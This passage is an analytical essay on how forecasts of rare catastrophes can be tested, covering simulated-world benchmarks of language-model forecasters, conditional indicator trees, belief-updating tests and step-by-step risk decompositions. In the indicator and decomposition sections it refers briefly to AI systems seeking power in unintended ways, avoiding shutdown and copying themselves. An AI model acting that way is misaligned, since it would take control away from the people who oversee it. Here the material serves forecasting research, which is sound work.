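Each seed question has one true answer, so testing small probabilities takes hundreds of questions. In a computer simulation, an assessor can restart the same situation a thousand times with different random numbers and count how often an event occurs. If it occurs in 15 runs, its probability is about 1.5%, with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. The assessor can then compare a forecast with this estimate instead of a single outcome.

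*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 language models this way. Its test of rare events used Micropolis, an open-source version of the city-building game SimCity, with nobody playing. The researchers let 15 cities develop, paused each at two points, and gave the models a written report on the city's condition, history and past disasters. The models then answered 25 yes-or-no questions about what would happen within three, five, seven and ten game years. The researchers ran each paused city forward 1,000 times to find the true probabilities.

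Of the 3,000 questions, 940 concerned events that happened in at least one run but no more than 5% of runs. The average true probability of these events was 1.5%. The models' average forecasts for them ranged from 5% to 30%, so every model overestimated them on average. More capable models tended to overestimate less: the correlation between a model's average forecast and its score on a general index of capabilities was −0.68.

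Lee and colleagues scored these forecasts in excess bits. If q is the true probability and f is the forecast, the penalty is

q log₂(q/f) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − f)).

This is the expected logarithmic score of the forecast minus the expected score of the true probability, so a perfect forecast gets zero. For an event with a true probability of 1.5%, the penalty is 0.42 bits for a forecast of 30%, 0.025 for 5% and 0.039 for 0.1%. The equivalent Brier penalty, (f − q)², reverses the order of the last two and is about six times larger for 5% than for 0.1%.

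No model beat a forecaster who always said 5%, but that comparison is unfair because such a forecaster knows in advance that no probability in the set exceeds 5%. Sixteen models beat a fairer baseline, the average probability of similar events in the other cities.

### Selecting questions by their true probability

Part of the overestimation may come from how Lee and colleagues selected the questions. The true probabilities depend on everything in the simulator, while the models are given only a report. For example, 200 cities might have identical reports, with a true chance of disaster of 1% in half of them and 9% in the other half. A model that forecasts 5% for all 200 is perfectly calibrated and could not have done better with the report. But a set limited to true probabilities of 5% or less contains only the 100 cities at 1%, where the model's forecasts are five times the true chance.

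The same selection makes forecasts of more likely events look too low. Lee and colleagues found both patterns in Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which five computer-controlled civilizations compete. On 300 rare-event questions with an average true probability of 2%, the models' average forecasts ranged from 13% to 34%. On questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%, every model's average forecast was too low. The forecasts correlated only weakly with the true probabilities (0.19), and any forecaster who cannot tell likely events from unlikely ones will produce both patterns.

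Selection could also explain some of the link with capability. A model that extracts more information from the report can more often tell the 1% cities from the 9% cities, so it will overestimate the rare events less even if its general calibration is no better. In Freeciv, the nine models that beat the average-based baseline on rare events also gave the lowest forecasts overall, which made them less accurate on the likelier events.

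Lee and colleagues left out 826 city questions about events that never happened in 1,000 runs, and any forecast above zero for those would almost certainly be too high. The result still has some value, because more capable models also did better across all 3,000 questions, with none left out (a correlation of 0.80). Grouping the questions by forecast corrects the selection problem, as it does for forecasts judged only after disasters.

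Lee and colleagues report that the size of the overestimate depends on how the questions are asked. In the city test, they put 50 questions in each prompt, told the model it was an expert superforecaster, and named the Brier score as the scoring rule, even though the headline results for rare events use excess bits. They also ran most models at their lowest reasoning setting. A model given fewer questions at once and more time to reason might give quite different probabilities.

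### New information and interventions

People who estimate the risk of a catastrophe must constantly decide how much a new development should change their estimate. Lee and colleagues tested this by asking how likely an event was in a game of Freeciv, revealing a fact about the next 30 turns, such as that a civilization loses three cities, and asking again. The true answer to the second question is how often the event happened in the runs where the fact held.

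When the fact changed the true probability by more than five percentage points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86 to 94% of the time. But they often moved them too far or not far enough, and on average the fact didn't improve the forecasts. The models' average Brier penalty afterwards was 0.119. Someone who started from the true probability and ignored the fact would have had a penalty of 0.015, so most of the models' error came from their first estimates.

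In an epidemic simulator, the models had to predict infections if 25%, 50% or 90% of a population received a vaccine. All 23 models compared did better than a forecast that ignored the vaccine. But when there was no vaccine, only seven of 24 beat a standard set of epidemic equations that used only the information in the report. Better forecasts were possible, so the hidden parts of the simulation cannot explain all of the models' errors.

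### Do results from simulations transfer?

Language models underestimated how large quantities would get in both the game Freeciv and real data. Outcomes should exceed a forecaster's 75th percentile at most 25% of the time. When models forecast quantities in Freeciv 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded it 56% of the time. Lee and colleagues then gave models historical records of measles in US states from 1928 to 1962, and outcomes 20 weeks ahead exceeded the 75th percentile 82% of the time. Models can therefore overestimate rare yes-or-no events and still underestimate quantities, so their overestimates of rare events don't show that they exaggerate dangers in general.

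The models' rankings on the simulations also agree closely with their rankings on two of three tests of real-world questions. General capability may explain this agreement, because the relationships were too uncertain to distinguish from zero after adjusting for it. All three tests concern ordinary questions rather than catastrophes.

Lee and colleagues tested no human forecasters, so their results don't show whether superforecasters or AI experts overestimate rare events. People could easily read the same reports and answer the same questions, though. The simulations could also cover much rarer events. One ten-year run of a city takes about 0.11 seconds on a single processor core, so ten million runs would take less than two weeks. A one-in-a-million event would occur in about ten of them.

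### Percentages or odds

A test of human forecasters would have to specify how they state their answers, because the format can greatly affect the small probabilities they give. After the extinction tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, then asked people from the same sample again in a different format. The second time, respondents saw ten examples of probabilities, including a coin flip (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and then filled in X in "a 1-in-X chance".

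| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds, after examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The survey changed both the answer format and the examples, so the format may not be responsible for the whole difference. The lightning and president examples could have drawn people towards very small numbers, but percentages could equally have drawn them towards numbers between 1 and 99. A commenter under the institute's announcement suggested an experiment that could separate these effects by giving some people percentages with rare examples and others odds with common ones.

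Neither percentages nor "1 in X" figures are obviously the right format. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a paper on presenting risks to the public, suggests expected frequencies, such as 3 in 1,000, for probabilities below 1%, because percentages would need decimals. But it advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators, because some readers think a 1-in-700 risk is greater than a 1-in-500 risk, since 700 is the larger number. Asking for a number out of one million would avoid both problems, though the paper's advice is about reading probabilities and may not apply to stating them.

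The survey doesn't show that specialists would change their answers as much. Many had thought about extinction before the tournament, and superforecasters use probabilities all the time. Superforecasters also gave tiny numbers even when answering in percentages, with estimates for extinction by AI that spanned about 11 orders of magnitude. Their median might therefore move very little.

Yet an effect much smaller than the 600,000-fold change in the public's answers could still change the dispute between the two groups, because the AI experts' 3% is only eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Another commenter imagined that asking for odds might lower the superforecasters' estimates a thousandfold and the experts' ten-thousandfold. The medians would then be about 1 in 260,000 and 1 in 330,000, and the experts would be the less worried group. We have no evidence that this would happen, but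 we can't rule it out from the tournament's figures, because specialists gave their estimates only as percentages.

Researchers could use simulated worlds to find out. They could randomly assign superforecasters and AI experts to answer in percentages or odds, then ask them about events whose true probabilities range from 5% down to one in a million. If one format made both groups' answers ten times too high, that would be a reason to doubt the level of their extinction estimates, but not the ratio between the two groups' estimates. If the format affected one group much more than the other, the ratio would be in doubt too.

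## What can conditional forecasts and trees of indicators test?

A conditional forecast gives the probability of the catastrophe if some nearer event happens. It links the two events directly, whereas seed questions and simulations test people on events with no direct link to the catastrophe. The nearer event may resolve within a few years, and an assessor can then check at least part of what the forecaster said.

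Let U be the target event and C the nearer event, or indicator. A forecaster's probabilities have to satisfy

P(U) = P(U|C) × P(C) + P(U|not C) × P(not C),

where P(U|C) means the probability of U given that C happens. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction at 1%, gives the indicator a 20% chance, and would raise the risk to 3% if it happened. Then

1% = 3% × 0.2 + P(U|not C) × 0.8,

so P(U|not C) must be 0.5%. This forecaster can't treat the indicator as bad news if it happens and as no news if it doesn't. The identity also limits how alarming an indicator can be. P(U|C) can't exceed P(U)/P(C), which is 5% here, because otherwise the first term alone would be more than 1%.

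A conditional tree links several indicators. Each indicator splits every branch in two, so two indicators give four combinations and four give 16. Each combination has its own probability and estimate of the final risk.

### Measuring how informative an indicator is

A good indicator has a reasonable chance of happening and would change the forecaster's estimate a lot. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, a report from the Forecasting Research Institute, combine these two qualities in one number. If an estimate moves from p to q, the size of the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

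D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This is the excess-bits formula from the simulation tests, except that it uses natural logarithms. The old estimate is the forecast, and the new one is the true probability. The indicator's value is the average of D over its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In the example, that is 0.2 × 0.01316 + 0.8 × 0.00155 = 0.00387.

McCaslin and colleagues then divide by the largest possible value, which is what the forecaster would expect to gain from an oracle who revealed whether U will happen:

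−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

For a risk of 1% this is 0.0560, so the indicator resolves 6.9% of the forecaster's uncertainty. Other indicators for the same forecaster might look like this:

| Indicator | P(C) | P(U given C) | P(U given not C) | Uncertainty resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 20% | 3% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| Dramatic but very unlikely | 0.1% | 50% | 0.95% | 2.9% |
| Likely but weakly related | 50% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

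The measure uses only the forecaster's own probabilities, so it shows how much they expect to learn from an indicator. Someone with a badly mistaken view of AI could therefore give an irrelevant indicator a high score.

### Trees built from expert interviews

Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk, along with three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, then suggested events that were at least 10% likely by an early date, usually 2030, and would raise that probability a lot. They chose the best one, assumed it had happened, and repeated the exercise for two later dates. The interviewers noticed that people tended to propose dramatic but unlikely events, which often score poorly.

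The team turned the answers into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the outcome. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute rating each question, then around 20 minutes on each one in a shortlist. Eleven experts each rated a few of the shortlisted questions. The superforecasters' average estimate of the extinction risk was 0.25%, and the experts' was 16.8%.

| Indicator | Uncertainty resolved, superforecasters | Uncertainty resolved, experts |
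|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and a panel of experts finds the world's response ineffective | 6.3% | not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems cut off many people's access to money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system because it seeks power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| By 2070, spending on AI is high, experts find alignment very difficult, and politicians pay too little attention | 0.5% | 10.2% |
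| By 2070, no AI system is both generally capable and aligned | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The superforecasters tended to learn most from concrete harms, while several of the experts' best indicators concerned alignment, which is roughly whether a system reliably pursues the goals its developers intended. But only four to six experts rated each question, and no difference between individual questions was statistically significant.

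McCaslin and colleagues compared these questions with popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the average interview question was nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the average platform question. The comparison somewhat favours the interview questions, because the same eight superforecasters had helped shortlist them with quick ratings, whereas the platform questions were chosen mainly for popularity.

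One person can also dominate an average of eight. The indicator about AI cutting off people's access scored 3.6% largely because of one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance and would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The indicator resolved 25% of that person's uncertainty, compared with an average of about 0.5% for the other seven.

Seven of the superforecasters then completed a full tree with four indicators: the first three in the table, plus a panel of experts judging by 2030 that extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible at low cost. The seven would multiply their risk estimate by 10.7 if all four happened and by 0.3 if none did. Asking about combinations was essential because the effects of separate indicators could not simply be multiplied together. When the superforecasters had rated the indicators separately, the average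 increases were 23.2, 13.4, 2.4 and 1.9 times. Their product is about 1,400, which would take a risk of 0.25% well past 100%.

Two superforecasters also roughly quadrupled their starting estimates between the main survey in July 2023 and the tree survey in early 2024, from 0.1% to 0.4% and from 1% to 4.2%. These changes were larger than most of the indicators would have caused, and they happened years before any indicator was due to resolve.

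### Why near-term answers may not settle the disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute also looked for indicators that would bring opposing camps closer. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven participants were concerned about AI and 11 were sceptical, including nine superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the concerned participants spent a median of 31 hours reading, forecasting and arguing, and the sceptics spent a median of 80. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

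The participants searched for "cruxes", questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI had abilities such as copying itself and avoiding being shut down. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a real demonstration. The concerned group would worry less if years of progress passed without one. Even so, the institute calculated that learning the answer to one of the top cruxes could be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of participants, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7.

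The identity at the start of this section helps explain why the figure is so low. Each forecaster's current estimate is the average of the estimates they might hold later. Suppose one forecaster gives 20%, another gives 0.1%, and both think an indicator is 50% likely. Learning whether it occurs will change both estimates, but the expected gap between them is still 19.9 points, as long as the first forecaster's estimate stays higher whichever way it turns out.

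An indicator can be expected to narrow the gap between two forecasters only if they disagree about how likely the indicator is. For example, a concerned forecaster might give the indicator an 80% chance and plan to put the probability of the rare event at 24% if the indicator occurs and 4% if it doesn't. A sceptic might give the indicator a 20% chance and plan to move to 0.4% or 0.025%. Their current forecasts are then 20% and 0.1%, a gap of 19.9 points. The gap widens to 23.6 points if the indicator occurs and shrinks to about 4 if it doesn't. If the indicator is given a compromise probability of 50%, the expected gap is 13.8 points.

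Both groups in the collaboration gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant tasks requiring thought. They disagreed more about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. But the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity within the next thousand years, not far below the concerned group's 40%. Much of the dispute is therefore about how fast change will come after 2030, which a question resolving in 2030 can barely test.

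Some indicators may even widen the disagreement between the camps. When McCaslin and colleagues asked about a world with no aligned AI system in 2070, experts raised their estimates of extinction risk by half on average, but superforecasters lowered theirs by a fifth. The superforecasters may have inferred that such a world probably has no very capable AI.

The wording of an indicator can also reverse its effect. Experts in the tree study would have nearly doubled their estimates if AI systems cut off people's access to money or voting. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group, which included many of the same people, would have lowered its estimate after a series of escalating AI disasters, mostly because it expected society to respond. In a reply to a reader about this contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute cautioned that the samples were tiny. Both answers make sense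 because P(U|C) depends on both what a disaster reveals about AI and what people do afterwards.

### A capability that arrived years early

The condition in one forecast about AI was met almost immediately. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters. It asked how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000. The median expert said 0.3%, but 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists by early 2026 on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

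Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. Williams and colleagues then tested existing models and found that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. According to METR (2026), o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties.

The survey also asked about countermeasures. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to get around safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* presents this as evidence that experts think the risk is manageable. The estimates are good evidence of what experts think, but nobody has tested whether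 those measures would cut the risk by two-thirds.

### The indicator, the update and the conditional probability

The virology result clearly showed that the participants expected the capability used as the indicator several years later than it arrived. The forecast of the indicator is the easiest part of a conditional forecast to test, and an assessor can score it like any other proxy event.

The experts' answers implied that they would then raise their estimates to 1.5%, but the only way to find out is to ask the same people again. There is reason to doubt that they would. Later in 2025, after o3 had passed the test, the 77 forecasters in the laboratory-trial study gave a median of 0.3% for a similar outbreak in 2028, no higher than the first group's estimate before anyone knew about o3's result. But they were different people answering a slightly different question, and some of them may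 not have heard about the result.

A forecaster can have good reason not to update as promised. Other things happen before an indicator resolves, and the forecaster may learn that the indicator means less than it seemed to. The later laboratory trial, in which language models gave novices no significant help, is a good reason to take a virology test less seriously. An assessor could separate these effects by asking forecasters to list what else had changed their minds, or by surveying them immediately before and after the indicator resolves. Parry and colleagues came close to the second design, because their forecasters gave estimates for various trial results and answered again after the real one. McCaslin and colleagues suggest a similar follow-up when their questions begin to resolve in 2030.

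Research on belief updating suggests that the size of promised updates deserves suspicion. In experiments and in data from betting and financial markets, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Most indicators of AI risk are weak evidence about extinction, so forecasters may be promising to move too far. The way the question is put matters too. In the experiments reported in *The Inference‐Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (2026), participants underreacted when they judged what state the world was in, but overreacted to the same evidence when they revised a forecast of what would happen next. (Language models also got the size of their updates wrong in simulated games.)

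If every expert had moved to 1.5% on the day o3's result came out, we would know that they updated as they said they would, but not whether 1.5% was the right conditional probability. A year without an epidemic would add little evidence, because it would favour 0.3% over 1.5% by a likelihood ratio of only 0.997/0.985, or about 1.01.

An assessor could in principle pool conditional forecasts of many different rare events, but could score only those whose conditions are met, and most are not. Out of 1,000 conditional forecasts whose conditions are each 20% likely, about 200 could be scored. If each of those gave the final event a 3% chance, the expected number of final events would be six.

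### Testing how beliefs move

One test of updating needs neither a list of indicators nor a promise about them. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, start from the idea that people who keep changing their minds ought, on average, to be getting more certain. They measure movement by adding up the squares of a forecaster's revisions, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster,

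expected sum of (new p − old p)² = expected fall in p(1 − p).

The proof is short. If a forecaster moves from p to q, the squared revision minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

Rational forecasters can't expect their forecasts to move in a particular direction, because if they did, they would already have changed them. The expected value of q is therefore p, so the right-hand side is zero on average.

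Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with the probability that two coin tosses will both be heads, which starts at 25%. If the first toss is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16 either way. If the first toss is tails, it drops to 0% and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75.

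The identity holds for the extinction forecaster in the first example as well. There is a 20% chance of a move from 1% to 3% and an 80% chance of a move from 1% to 0.5%, so the expected movement is

0.2 × 0.02² + 0.8 × 0.005² = 0.0001.

Uncertainty falls from 0.0099 to an average of 0.0098, a difference of the same size.

Too much movement suggests that a forecaster overreacts to news or forgets what they knew before, while too little suggests that they underreact or cling to their first impression. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events from 2011 to 2014. On average, these forecasters moved 20% more than their falling uncertainty justified, and those who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. Prices in a large sports betting market moved almost exactly as much as they should have, once Augenblick and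 Rabin removed what looked like trading noise. Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, found that Americans' expectations about their wages moved more than five times as much as they should have.

The test needs only a series of probabilities for the same event, and the event doesn't have to resolve. This makes it one of the few tests that an assessor could apply directly to forecasts of extinction. Repeated surveys of AI experts could supply such series.

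### Why the test is weak for small probabilities

Augenblick and Rabin advise using their main statistical test only when total movement is at least 3. The expected movement on a question that resolves is p(1 − p), where p is the first forecast. To reach that total, an assessor would need about 12 questions that start at 50%, but about 300 that start at 1% and nearly 800 that start at 0.38%. The test also still depends on rare events happening. Among 300 events with a 1% chance, about three will occur, and if forecasts stay near 1% until then, the jumps to 100% in those three cases will supply almost all the movement.

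Forecasts of extinction won't resolve, so the assessor has to rely on small revisions. A forecaster who starts at 1% and alternates monthly between 1% and 3% adds only 0.0004 to the sum of squared revisions each month. Augenblick and Rabin show that a rational forecaster who starts at 1% has at most a 5% chance of that sum exceeding 0.198. The alternating forecaster would take 495 months, or about 41 years, to reach 0.198. Someone who alternated between 40% and 60% would reach the corresponding limit in about ten years.

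The test becomes more sensitive if movement is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence and uncertainty by the oracle's value from the tree study. Augenblick and Rabin note that the equality still holds with these measures. This version gives more weight to changes near zero, so the forecaster who alternates between 1% and 3% would cross the equivalent limit after about 100 months. Both limits are conservative. Data from many forecasters would shorten the test, but by less if they all react to the same news.

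<br>

Too little movement is even harder to detect. Suppose a forecaster starts at 1% and lowers the estimate by 0.01 percentage points after each of 100 quiet periods, until it reaches zero. Total movement is 0.000001, far less than the 0.0099 fall in uncertainty. A rational person's estimate should behave this way when a danger fails to appear, because the large movements all occur in histories where the catastrophe happened. Augenblick and Rabin warn that their standard test will often reject rational forecasters in cases like this.

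The test also can't detect whether an estimate is too high or too low. A person who says 1% every month for 20 years passes, and so does one who says 20%, because in both cases there is no movement and no fall in uncertainty.

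## Does breaking a risk into steps make it testable?

Decomposition splits a small probability into larger ones that people may find easier to judge. For example, an event with a 1% chance might require four steps, each with a chance of about 32%. Superforecasters earned their track records on probabilities of that size, so decomposition seems to move the problem from a range where nobody has a track record to one where some people do.

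Steps can combine in two ways. In a chain, every step has to occur:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B).

In a list of alternative causes, any one of them is enough. If the causes are independent and have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance that at least one occurs is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Engineers use both in a fault tree, which starts from a failure and works backward to its causes. Suppose a reactor loses cooling if its main pump and its backup pump both fail, or if a pipe bursts. The main pump has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the backup has a 5% chance of failing when the main pump does, and the pipe has a 0.02% chance of bursting. The pumps contribute 0.05% and the pipe 0.02%, for a total of about 0.07%. (A conditional tree is different, because the catastrophe can happen without its indicators.)

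### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made one of the best-known estimates of this kind for AI. He estimated the chance that by 2070 AI systems will seek power in ways nobody intended and cause an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic loss of the value humanity's future could have had.

| Step, assuming all the earlier ones | Probability | Product so far |
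|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
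| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith published the 5% figure in April 2021. In May 2022 he added a note putting the risk above 10%, but he didn't give new probabilities for the steps, so readers can't tell which steps he changed his mind about. When he tried low and high values for every step, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

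Breaking the risk into steps makes part of the estimate testable. Forecasters can score estimates for the first two steps long before any catastrophe, and the fourth step has a dollar threshold. But each step will have only one outcome, and the last is largely a judgment about what would be valuable, which no outcome can settle.

### Small errors in every step

Small errors in individual steps can produce a large error in their product. If a forecaster's figure for each of six steps is a fifth too low, the product is 0.8⁶, or 26%, of what it should be. Carlsmith puts his last step at 95%, so that figure can't be a fifth too low, but if the other five were, correcting them would raise his total from 5.1% to 15.7%.

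An ordinary track record might not reveal such errors. If a forecaster says 40% when the true frequency is 50%, the forecast is a fifth too low, but an assessor would need about 190 independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 95% level. A forecaster could therefore pass a reasonable calibration test on moderate probabilities and still understate a six-step risk fourfold.

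Errors can also go in different directions and partly cancel out. Let p̂ᵢ be the estimate for step i, and let P̂ be the product of the estimates. Then

Var(ln P̂) = Σ Var(ln p̂ᵢ) + 2 Σ Cov(ln p̂ᵢ, ln p̂ⱼ),

where the second sum covers every pair of steps. A covariance is positive if someone who errs upward on one step tends to err upward on the other. Suppose each of six estimates is typically off by about 35% (a standard deviation of 0.3 in the logarithm). If the errors are independent, the product is typically off by a factor of 2.1. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 4.0.

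Correlated errors seem likely when one person estimates the whole chain, because general optimism about AI would lower their estimate for every step. The number of pairs of steps whose errors could be correlated also grows quickly, from 10 with five steps to 45 with ten. Jackson and colleagues, whose report draws on a workshop with 22 experts, write that most current AI risk models assume their parameters are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified.

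### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination, while Silver's figures for the two remaining stages implied at most 25%.

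Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used this example to argue against such chains and named the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith acknowledges the same dangers in his own estimate. When judging a step, people may not fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened. They may also be reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so that every added step lowers the overall probability. And the conclusion can come true even if some of the steps don't happen.

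A simple model shows how much the failure to imagine earlier steps can matter. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong candidate has a 90% chance of passing each of six stages, and a weak one has a 10% chance. Before the contest, the chance of passing any particular stage is 50%, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. The correct answer is

0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 27%.

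Each success is evidence that the candidate is strong, so the chance of passing rises from 50% at the first stage to 82% at the second and about 90% at the later ones. A candidate who has passed four stages has an 81% chance of passing the last two.

The *Multiple stage fallacy* entry suggests that Silver made this kind of mistake. A low figure may have been reasonable in August 2015, but someone who had just watched Trump pass four stages should have expected him to do well in the next two. Splitting the forecast into stages did at least provide evidence against it months before the nomination, because Silver's figures gave Trump at most a 1-in-16 chance of passing the first four.

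In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman defends the method. His staged estimate of whether cryonics would work was Yudkowsky's other example. He agrees that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages, but he had wanted cryonics to work, and he thinks writing out the steps makes people consider obstacles they would otherwise overlook. The formula for a chain is correct, so the objection is to the numbers people put into it. Yudkowsky chose his two examples to illustrate the mistake, and they don't show how often people make it.

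Carlsmith tried to check his estimate by rewriting the argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is also about 5%, but he admits he had grown used to thinking in six steps. A better test would randomly assign forecasters to three-step, six-step and twelve-step versions of the same argument.

The estimate may also depend on whether the steps lead to catastrophe or to safety. In *Eli's review of Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, the forecaster Eli Lifland objects that Carlsmith's steps lead to catastrophe, and would rather ask whether humanity will reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If that took five successes and a forecaster gave each of them 80%, the chance of reaching safety would be only 33%. A reluctance to give high probabilities would then exaggerate the danger instead of understating it.

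### Lists that lose or gain causes

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that lists of alternative causes have the opposite problem to chains. If people are reluctant to assign less than 1% to anything that sounds possible, ten independent causes at 1% each give a total of 9.6%, and 50 give 39%.

Leaving causes out has a large effect too. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked people why a car might fail to start. Some saw a full tree with six named causes and a branch for all other problems, and they assigned about 8% of failures to that last branch. Others saw a tree without the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism, which the first group had blamed for 39% of failures. The branch for other problems should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. People spread most of the missing 39 points across the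 causes they could still see, and experienced mechanics made the same mistake.

Tversky and Koehler (1994) found in *Support Theory* that people assign a higher total probability when more causes are named. Students put the chance that a death was due to natural causes at 58%, but their estimates for heart disease (22%), cancer (18%) and other natural causes (33%) added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the single estimate was 32% and the parts added up to 53%, which brought the total for the parts of both categories to 126%.

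So the same beliefs about AI could produce a low estimate from a detailed chain and a high one from a detailed list. If the two estimates differ, at least one is wrong, but the difference doesn't show which.

Calibrated steps give a calibrated total only if the forecaster estimates each step assuming all the earlier ones have occurred, and only if the model includes every path to the catastrophe. Carlsmith says his own estimate is a lower bound because some paths don't fit his six steps, and he would add a percentage point or two for them.

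### The record of nuclear power

Nuclear power offers the best outside check on decomposition, because engineers have computed how often rare accidents should happen and enough reactors have run to compare those figures with the accidents that occurred. The first large study of this kind, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation.

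The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the study's figure implies about one core melt. How badly the record contradicts this depends on what counts as a reactor and as an accident.

| What to count | Reactor-years | Expected | Observed | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US power reactors only | about 5,000 | 0.25 | 1 | 22% |
| Accidents worldwide (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima) | about 20,000 | 1 | 3 | 8% |
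| Melted reactors worldwide, with three at Fukushima | about 20,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.4% |
| The same, plus five partial meltdowns at early reactors | about 20,000 | 1 | 10 | 1 in 9 million |

The last row includes experimental reactors and small early power plants, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit, where some fuel melted in 1966. Engineers have since abandoned most of those designs. The 1975 study analysed two American reactors, so its figure may not apply to Chernobyl, which had a Soviet design and whose operators had switched off safety systems for a test. But an analyst could defend almost any calculation by excluding every accident with an unusual cause, since rare accidents tend to have unusual causes.

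One tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so they are closer to one independent test of the calculation than to three. Someone estimating how many reactors the world will lose should still count all three.

I would not read the table as a clear failure for the study. If we count three accidents, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 2,300 reactor-years, which includes the study's figure. If we count five, it runs from about 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 1,700, which excludes it. The study's figure was probably too low for the world's reactors as a whole, perhaps by a factor of three to five.

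The study was better at identifying what could go wrong. It concluded that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe, which had worried designers most. Four years later, a small leak and a series of operator errors led to the accident at Three Mile Island. Before the accident, a review panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis had found that the study greatly understated its uncertainty.

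AI is a harder case than a reactor, because engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail. Jackson and colleagues warn that this kind of analysis assumes people can identify failures in advance, an assumption that fits AI systems poorly because they operate in open-ended settings.

### From benchmark scores to cyberattacks

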